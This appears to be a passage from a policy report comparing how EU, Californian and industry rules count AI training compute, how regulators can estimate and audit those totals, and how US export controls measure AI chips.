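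Erben and colleagues also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. They count the compute used to run the teacher if it gives the student "soft labels", meaning the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, but not if it only writes reusable text. It is debatable whether soft labels pass their test, because a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on how much the student has learned, and a developer could store and reuse them. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that still need work.

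Counting the teacher's training in full would put every student of a very large model over the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. New York dropped its provision on distilled models, and SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. In the EU, the Commission can designate a capable student as posing systemic risk, whatever its total.

The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and the JRC paper by Erben and colleagues all leave discarded training runs out of a model's total, and SB 53 doesn't mention them. For example, a developer might train several trial versions to find the best mixture of data, then start again and train the final model. The Forum argues that the final model doesn't explicitly include anything from the discarded versions. The Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through lessons people learn, such as research that leads to a more efficient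 training method. The JRC paper treats such experiments as contributions to the field in general.

That last argument is less convincing when a company keeps the results secret and uses them to improve its own next model. Two developers could then report the same total for equally good models, even if one used twice as much computation to work out how to train its model. But most research helps several later models, and it would be hard to divide the computation fairly among them. If a developer starts training its final model from the parameters of an abandoned version, however, the Commission does count the computation that produced those parameters.

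### Merged models and mixtures of experts

Developers can merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, specialises each with another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and merges them. Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add the specialised training of both copies, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the full totals of the two copies would give 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, because it would count the base twice. The Commission also includes the training behind all the merged parameters, though its annex doesn't specify how to treat a shared base.

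The JRC paper acknowledges that its total exaggerates what the merged model can do, since merging two models does not usually make the result twice as capable. It also raises the concern that strict counting could discourage a useful technique. The Frontier Model Forum would add up the computation for separately trained models if the developer combines them and then trains the result further, but not if they only work side by side, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter in the same product.

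A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. The JRC study counts only the experts in use. Suppose a model has 500 billion parameters, uses 50 billion at a time, and trains on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, it takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Counting all the parameters would give 3 × 10^25, but most of those operations were never performed. The Commission's method should also give the lower figure, since it is based on the operations performed.

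A developer can also build a mixture of experts out of existing models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. They would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP before any further training, because they think combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way, and say regulators may have to reconsider if it happens. The European Commission counts the training behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model, so its total would be 10^26 FLOP. The two totals differ by a factor of ten, as do the European and Californian thresholds.

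### Low-precision arithmetic and repeated work

There is much more agreement on number formats. The Commission, the JRC authors and the Forum all count each operation once, however many bits it uses. Erben and colleagues explain that a model trained in FP32 performs only slightly better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. Since the total is meant to indicate capability, they see little reason to give the longer format more weight. SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations without distinguishing between formats.

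The total therefore measures arithmetic, not chip time or cost. Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's speed, so a company that switches from FP16 to FP8 could add up to twice as many operations to its total in a month on the same machines. The American export-control measure of a chip, by contrast, takes the number of bits into account.

Some new designs make the equal-counting rule harder to apply. BitNet, for example, replaces most multiplications with simpler operations on single-bit parameters. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations such a model actually performs, but then suggest, based on energy use, that its total could be as little as a thirty-eighth of the usual estimate. An addition still counts as one operation however little energy it uses, and removing every multiplication from an even mix of multiplications and additions would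 only halve the count. An energy-based adjustment would create a different metric, which would need its own threshold.

Developers sometimes save memory by discarding some intermediate results of a training step and calculating them again when needed. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude these repeated calculations from a model's total because they don't make the model more capable. A developer that measures its total from the activity of its chips would have to subtract them.

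### One model, three totals

Suppose a company trains a language model and keeps all its data private. It uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, 2 × 10^24 to generate a reusable synthetic dataset in advance, and 4 × 10^24 for runs that it discards.

| Computation | JRC test | Commission's annex | All development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
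| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data | Not counted | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Discarded runs | Not counted | Not counted | 4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Above the EU threshold of 10^25? | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the Commission's figure matters in practice, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties unless it can rebut the presumption. None of the four definitions uses the total for all development, but a government that wanted to limit a company's overall spending on AI might. The most natural reading of SB 53 gives 9 × 10^24, because the law refers to training and later modifications but doesn't mention generating data. The choice of total has no effect on this model in California, since all three totals are far below 10^26.

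Small changes would move the model across the European threshold. If the company published its synthetic dataset, the Commission's total would fall to 9 × 10^24. If it generated the same amount of data during reinforcement learning, using the model's latest version each time, the JRC total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25. If it used only 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, that stage would make up about 18% of the JRC total, and the practical-significance exception could reduce the reported figure to 7 × 10^24.

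The gap between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 is smaller than the 30% error that the Commission allows in an estimate. Better measurement can reduce that error, but two companies using different definitions would still report different totals even if both measured perfectly.

### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad definition is harder to get around. Suppose the company in the example cut its pretraining to 5 × 10^24 FLOP and spent 2 × 10^25 on a much better synthetic dataset. Under the JRC test, the model's total would fall to 7 × 10^24, although the company had used far more computation and might well have a stronger model. Under the Commission's rule, the total would rise to 2.7 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues themselves warn that any definition encourages developers to find designs that comply with its wording but defeat its purpose.

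A broad definition makes it harder to say which model a piece of computation belongs to. If the company used its original synthetic dataset, which took 2 × 10^24 operations to generate, to train five models, the Commission's wording suggests that all of those operations count towards each model's total. That is reasonable for deciding whether each model is above the threshold. But a government that added up the five totals to see how much computation the company had used would count the dataset five times. The company might also have made the data two years earlier, for another project, and kept no record of how much computation it took.

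A narrow definition requires fewer records, and a developer can usually work out the total from its plans for the training run. California's law favours these qualities. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and consider how simple they are, whether developers can apply them before training begins, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must also take account of thresholds in international standards, so a common definition agreed elsewhere could influence its recommendations.

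For synthetic data that a developer generates itself, the Commission's approach seems better, because the developer can record the computation and excluding it creates an obvious way around the threshold. The JRC paper's argument is stronger for data from outside sources, where the developer often can't know how much computation was used. Regulators could also make the choice less important by asking for separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded runs. Anyone could calculate all three totals in the table from the company's four figures, but couldn't work out the other two totals from a single figure of 1.1 × 10^25.

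## Measuring the total and checking the figure

No meter records a model's training compute, so developers have to estimate it with a hardware-based or parameter-based method. Both calculations are short, but it is hard to get the inputs right and to show that they are right to someone who has no reason to trust the developer.

### Chips, time and utilisation

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four numbers:

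training compute = number of chips × peak speed in FLOP/s × running time in seconds × utilisation

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines works through the example of a language model with about a billion parameters whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 1.33 × 10^9 seconds of chip time. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, the developer uses the chips' average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

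Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a training run achieves. Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60% for language models. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations can't begin until others have finished. Of the four inputs, this is the one an outsider is least likely to know. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. If they ran for 68 days, they would have performed 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP at peak speed, so the real total could be anywhere from 1.9 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation to 5.7 × 10^25 at 60%, all of it above the European threshold of 10^25. For a run a third as long, the range would be 6 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^25, and an outsider who didn't know the utilisation couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold.

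The peak speed also has to match the number format. Using the FP8 figure for a run in FP16 would roughly double the estimate. Most training runs mix formats, but matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic, so the developer can use the peak for its format. When two jobs in different formats share a chip, current tools can't measure each job's utilisation separately. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format then. This may overstate the total, which they consider safer than understating it.

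Hardware failures interrupted the training of Llama 3 about every three hours but lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1%. However, they make the records unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails roughly every 30 minutes, so the JRC study suggests that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log for every chip.

### Six operations per parameter per token

The parameter-based estimate for a language model is simpler still:

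training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, the chip multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the chip works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass, so it adds four operations per parameter. The first calculation traces the error back to the previous layer of the model, and the second finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. If a developer freezes some parameters so that they don't change, the chip can skip the second calculation for them, and they take four operations instead of six.

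One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The token count includes repeated passes over the same data. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on a dataset of only 61 billion tokens, but ran through it 164 times. The model therefore processed 10 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would give less than 10^21.

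For Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It omits most of the computation for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. Meta trained the model mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation that includes attention at these lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula's result is only about 6% too low.

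The error would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts, and Erben and colleagues advise switching to a detailed formula if most of those texts exceed 100,000 tokens. The European Commission's guidance is less useful on this point. It recommends the simple formula for models with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in their input. Even for an input of 131,000 tokens, a twelfth is only about 11,000. Every modern language model has far more parameters than that, so developers can't use this test to tell when the simple formula will be inaccurate.

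Reinforcement learning needs a different calculation, because the model writes many tokens that it doesn't learn from. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on the best trillion. The writing takes 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12, or 10^24 FLOP, and the training takes 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.6 × 10^24. Applying the usual formula to the trillion training tokens would miss more than half of that total. To estimate this stage from parameters and tokens, a developer also needs to count the tokens in the attempts it discarded.

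### How far the estimates differ

The JRC study compares the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They were also closely correlated across small and large models, with an R² of 0.897, so one set of estimates accounts for about 90% of the variation in the other. This is good evidence that both methods measure the same thing. The correlation is less useful to a regulator with one model to classify, because training runs vary so much in size that the two sets can match well overall and still disagree by 40% on a particular model.

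An error of this size can decide the status of a model near a threshold. Suppose the parameter-based estimate for a model is 8.5 × 10^24 and the hardware-based one is 1.19 × 10^25, which is 1.4 times as much. Erben and colleagues propose taking the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures' product, which is 1.01 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. But in the study's annex, they recommend the harmonic mean, which is always lower when the figures differ. Here it is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Two governments that agreed to average the estimates would therefore need to specify which mean to use.

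When two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, their average is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. The average can still be more than 18% off the true figure, for example if the developer left the same stage of training out of both calculations.

The European Commission did not adopt the averaging proposal and instead lets a developer use any method that, in its "best judgement", is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. With that margin, a reported total of 9 × 10^24 could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the range includes the 10^25 threshold, so a developer can report honestly and within the margin but still put its model on the wrong side.

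A regulator can also use the margin to check two estimates for the same model. If they differ by more than a factor of about 1.86 (1.3 divided by 0.7), they can't both be within 30% of the true figure. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of up to a factor of two, so some estimates made honestly would fail this check.

Part of the error comes from timing, because European developers have to estimate the total before the main run. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training, a developer knows roughly how large the model will be and the most compute it could use. By the last two weeks, it has usually settled the design and the cluster, and small trial runs have shown what utilisation to expect. It knows the final total only when training ends. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting the longest and shortest planned duration with the forecast,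 so that the regulator gets a range as well as a single number.

### When two estimates are really one

Comparing the two estimates is a useful check only if they rest on different evidence. They often don't, because of the way developers calculate utilisation. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, starts from the number of tokens that the cluster processes per second. The developer multiplies this by the operations each token needs, which is six times the active parameters, and divides by the cluster's peak speed:

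utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

If the developer puts this into the hardware formula, the number of chips and the peak speed cancel out. Tokens per second multiplied by running time gives total tokens, so the formula reduces to 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which is the parameter-based estimate. The two estimates would therefore agree exactly even if the developer had misstated the size of the model.

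A real comparison needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as activity data from the chips or measurements by a cloud provider. Dividing the energy a training run used by the power each chip draws also gives an estimate of chip-hours, without relying on the developer's account of the model. The JRC study notes that the AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, though the data would have to be detailed enough to separate one training run from other electricity use in the building.

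### Who holds the records

| Record | Used for | Who is likely to have it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Hardware-based estimate | Developer, cloud provider, chip owner | Size of the cluster |
| Running time | Hardware-based estimate | Developer, cloud provider | Length of the run |
| Number format and utilisation | Hardware-based estimate | Developer; a cloud provider may be able to estimate utilisation | How efficiently the developer trains |
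| Active parameters | Parameter-based estimate | Developer | Design of the model |
| Training tokens | Parameter-based estimate | Developer | Amount of data |
| Electricity use | Cross-check | Developer, operator of the data centre | Approximate chip-hours |

Developers guard the parameter-based inputs more closely. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the leading companies have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts, though outsiders can still estimate training compute independently. A cloud provider, by contrast, has to know which chips a customer rented and for how long to bill them.

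The companies that use AI chips do not always own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI use, and warns that some of them mainly rent their capacity from other companies. A government with a register of chip owners would also have to check rental contracts to find out which company was training which model.

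Erben and colleagues mainly recommend hardware-based figures for regulation. These figures are simple to calculate, apply to any training method, and disclose less about the model. But a record of chip time doesn't show which operations belong in the total, and the developer has no such record for work done on other companies' machines. The parameter-based method can assign operations to each stage of training, so it suits rules that count some activities and exclude others, as the Commission's do.

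The JRC study therefore asks for both figures. Suppose a developer's chips performed 2 × 10^25 FLOP during a project, but its stage-by-stage calculation adds up to 9 × 10^24. The missing 1.1 × 10^25 might be discarded runs and repeated calculations, which the Commission lets developers leave out, or a stage that the developer forgot or chose not to mention. The regulator can use the hardware figure to see how much compute the developer has to explain, and the breakdown to ask about specific stages.

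### What makes a figure auditable

A figure is auditable if an outsider with specified records and access can reproduce it within a specified error. The statement "Our model took less than 10^26 FLOP" may be true, but it does not give an outsider the information needed to check it. It would be more useful to declare that the model took 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, give or take 15%, and that an auditor who visits the developer can recalculate the figure from the cluster's billing records, its activity data and the token count for each stage.

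Erben and colleagues cite the infrastructure and training sections of Meta's Llama 3 paper as an example of the documentation a regulator should want, although the paper lacks full details of the dataset and the dates of the training runs. An outsider can use the parameter count, token count and text lengths to reproduce the total compute to within a few percent, but can't establish from a published paper that those inputs are correct.

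The compute thresholds in force in 2026 all rely initially on figures that developers supply. In the EU, the developer chooses the method, makes the estimate and judges whether it falls within the margin. The Commission can demand the underlying documents, and the JRC study considers it highly feasible for the Commission to compare several estimates under its existing powers. The study would treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so discrepancies between two and ten times leave a lot of room for argument. Comparison would also fail to expose a developer that had falsified all its inputs consistently. The study concludes that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

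Cloud providers could supply independent evidence, because they can see how many chips a customer had, how fast the connections between them were and how long the customer used them. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for two months would suggest a large training run. But chip time mostly gives an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of it for other work. A provider also sees only the part of a run on its own machines. The evidence is weaker when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company, as with Google. Europe also faces a legal obstacle, since about 75% of data centres are outside the continent. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof.

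### Declared and undeclared runs

These methods all check a run that a developer has declared. When looking for an undeclared run, the regulator has no figure to test and may not know whom to ask, so it has to start with the companies that could have carried out such a run.

The JRC study discusses requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering law, and keeping a list of large clusters and their owners. Chip sellers could also report large sales. These records would show only capacity, since a large cluster may be used only to serve customers. They would give the regulator a reason to inquire but would not prove that a company had hidden anything. Locating undeclared data centres is harder still, and is mainly a problem for agreements between rival states.

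A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its performance. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a model that does much better on tests than its declared compute would suggest is worth investigating. This requires no secret information, and it might draw attention to a model whose developer had declared nothing. But a developer that had discovered a more efficient way to train would look just like one that was under-reporting. A regulator can use test results to choose which models to investigate, but they are too imprecise to show whether a total near a threshold exceeds it.

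Employees know things that inspectors can't learn from billing records or test scores. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for staff at developers and cloud providers to report violations, and they note that the EU's whistleblower directive already covers breaches of the AI Act. They also mention a more ambitious proposal for chips that log their own activity for inspectors to read. This technology did not exist in 2025, and using it widely would require cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers.

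### Disclosing all of a company's computation

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly publish how they divide up all their computation and have an independent auditor verify the breakdown. Unlike a model threshold, the proposal is meant to slow AI development by moving computation away from research that makes models more capable. Enforcing a limit on computation for that research would require knowing how companies use their computation. The system would measure a company's activity over a period such as two weeks, however many models it was working on.

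Measurement would start with a log of every job on the company's machines. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Depending on the kind of job, it would also record the model, the data or code, and whether the output would later feed into training. Entries would link to one another so that an auditor could, for example, trace an experiment back to the AI agent that started it. The log would leave out the text of customers' conversations where their contracts forbid the company to keep it.

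The company would then sort the jobs, using both AI classification and human review. Any work that made models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also made them safer. Other categories would include serving customers, monitoring for misuse, research with little effect on capabilities, and idle chips. To add up hours on different chips, the company would convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalent hours.

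Besides the shares, each disclosure would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, so that readers could judge whether the labels were fair. Projects that used more computation would be more likely to be sampled. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

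Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it during one. The main risks they describe are computation on machines that aren't logged and capabilities work labelled as something else. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure to evade the system, but no company has tried it yet. In a version of the proposal posted on the AI Futures Project blog (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they explain that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

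Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the limit being checked. They discuss capping capabilities work at 15% of a company's computation. If the error is 6% of all the company's computation, a reported 15% could really be as high as 21%. If it is 6% of the capabilities figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. Any agreement would have to specify which kind of error it allowed.

The log would also help with model thresholds, but it would not be enough by itself. It counts chip-hours, so an hour at 20% utilisation is recorded the same way as an hour at 60%. Across that range, a million H100 hours in BF16 could represent between 7 × 10^23 and 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the log also included the utilisation and number format of each training job, an auditor could calculate a model's total from the same records.

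Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) proposes measuring how compute is allocated, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The same job could count toward both figures, because the first classifies work by its purpose and the second by who led it.

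These percentages are shares of research compute, whereas Dean and Larsen propose reporting shares of all the compute a company uses. In their illustrative disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute and research unrelated to capabilities takes 4%. That 4% is about 6% of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's figure for safety, although the two categories are not identical. A reader who compared the 4% directly with Anthropic's 6% would wrongly conclude that Anthropic was devoting a 50% larger share to such work.

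A third way to measure the split is by spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&amp;D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. False statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties, which Dean and Larsen also want for their disclosures. But dollar figures don't convert reliably into operations, because prices differ between chips and contracts.

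Anthropic's July figures are the company's own estimates and cover a single week. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluation group METR had an early form of such access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. If a compute total were verified on those terms, METR could audit it, but everyone else, including foreign governments, would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

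## How export controls measure a chip

The American definition of an advanced AI chip is entry 3A090 on the Commerce Control List, the list of goods that may need an export licence. The entry covers graphics processors, tensor processors such as Google's TPU, programmable chips and several other types. Whether it controls a particular chip depends on two numbers, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the entry with its formula and control levels.

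### Total processing performance

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these computations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this figure because chipmakers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies.

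If a chip works in several formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest result. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. In FP8 it is twice as fast on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. Its general-purpose FP32 circuits give a lower result of 66.9 × 32, or about 2,140. The exporter must also use the speed for dense matrices, which excludes Nvidia's doubled figure for calculations with many zeros. These rules determine which of the H100's quoted speeds applies, which the 2023 executive order didn't specify for clusters.

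The choice of number format affects a chip's TPP unless halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. Suppose a chip performs 300 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 900 trillion at 4 bits. Its TPP is 3,600 (900 × 4) rather than 2,400 (300 × 8), so a company could push a chip over a control threshold by adding faster 4-bit circuits, even if many customers never used them.

### Performance density and the control levels

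performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised structures used in most advanced processors since the mid-2010s. It excludes memory stacked beside the processor.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
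| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

These levels date from October 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the changes a new rule made in November 2026, none of which alters the levels.

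Chips in paragraph a face the strictest treatment, and officials refuse licences to sell most of them to China by default. Paragraph b is a middle tier, where a company can sell data-centre chips under a licence exception if it first gives the government any notice the exception requires.

Without the density test, a company could stay below the TPP threshold of 4,800 by dividing a powerful design into smaller chips and selling them separately. An eighth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,980 but the same density as the whole chip, so paragraph a.2 would control it. A tenth of an H100 would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would not be controlled, because the entry covers nothing below 1,600. The two figures in paragraph a describe roughly the same level of technology on a very large die, since a die of about 811 square millimetres with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 5.92.

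The controls also depend on a chip's purpose. The entry exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker did not design or market it for data centres, however high its density. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,280. For China, Nvidia produced the 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,710. The 4090D's density is above 7, so it would fall under paragraph a.2 if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres.

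### Three Nvidia chips

| Chip | 16-bit speed, trillions per second | TPP | Die area, mm² | Performance density | Result under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Paragraph a |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Paragraph a |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside paragraphs a and b |

The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, has a TPP only 4% above the main threshold of 4,800. It also exceeds the density threshold by about 2%. The H100 has more than three times the A100's TPP on a slightly smaller die.

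Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule, and it falls just outside the middle tier. It misses paragraph b.1 only because its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, and paragraph b.2 only because its density is below 3.2. Nvidia makes it from the same die as the H100 but switches off many of the processing units. The unused silicon still counts towards the area, which lowers the density. If Nvidia had put the same processing power on a 700-square-millimetre die, the density would have been 3.4 and the H20 would have needed a licence or an exception.

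### From the speed of links to density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which restricted sales to China, introduced the first version of the entry. It already set a threshold of 4,800 for the product of speed and bit length, but it covered a chip only if the chip could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Fast links matter because thousands of chips training one model must constantly share results. The A100, with links of 600 GB/s, met both conditions.

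Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but had links of 400 GB/s. The H800, its Chinese version of the H100, likewise cut link speed from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s but kept the H100's full speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Buyers lost some efficiency in large clusters but very little in work that needed only one or a few chips. Since a chip needed a licence only if it met the conditions for both processing speed and link speed, Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing link speed alone.

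In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old criteria with the present paragraphs a and b. The bureau had received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 version, including complaints that only a few specialists could understand it, and said the new text simplified the calculations. Under the new test, the A800 and H800 needed licences because they had the same TPP as the chips they replaced. The rule also extended the controls beyond China and Macau to several dozen other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through third countries.

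Dropping the link criterion created a different gap. Link speed no longer affected the H20's classification, so Nvidia could give it the full 900 GB/s links of the H100. It could also give the chip faster memory.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write data in its memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100. This makes the H20 weak for pretraining large models but good for running them, and useful for generating the attempts in reinforcement learning.

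The United States first responded by controlling memory sold on its own. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor in most AI accelerators. The new paragraph 3A090.c applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. A stack that supplied 800 GB/s from 110 square millimetres would have 7.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The rule made it harder for Chinese companies to buy memory for their own processors, but the paragraph didn't apply to memory packaged inside a chip such as the H20.

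In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government did not change the levels in 3A090, so a Chinese customer or foreign regulator who checked the H20's TPP and density against the published entry would have wrongly concluded that Nvidia could sell it without a licence. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

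Memory bandwidth entered the published regulations in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. DRAM is computers' ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a form of it. According to JD Supra, President Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would allow such sales in exchange for a 25% fee.

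| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Limits for case-by-case review | Below 21,000 | Below 6,500 | |

The figures for the two chips come from Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Introl rounds the MI325X's speed to 1,300 trillion operations per second. AMD's own figure of 1,307.4 trillion gives a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

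The bureau defined bandwidth so that designers couldn't easily hide it. The definition counts all data that passes between the chip and its DRAM, wherever the memory is, unless the exporter has already included that traffic in the chip's link speed. Exporters must again report link speed in the application, although the policy sets no limit on it.

Meeting the two limits only gets the application considered. The model must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and American customers must have enough supply. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The easier policy applies to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau, but officials still presume they will refuse applications to supply a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere. The H200 remains a controlled chip under paragraph a. Since January 2026, an H200 bound for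 China can therefore get a more favourable review than a much weaker A800 bound for a Chinese company's data centre in another country.

### TPP as a quantity

A company can add up the TPP of different chips, just as it could add up the power ratings of different engines. The total is still a rate, so it doesn't depend on how long the chips run. American regulators have used such totals to set limits for whole shipments, buyers and countries.

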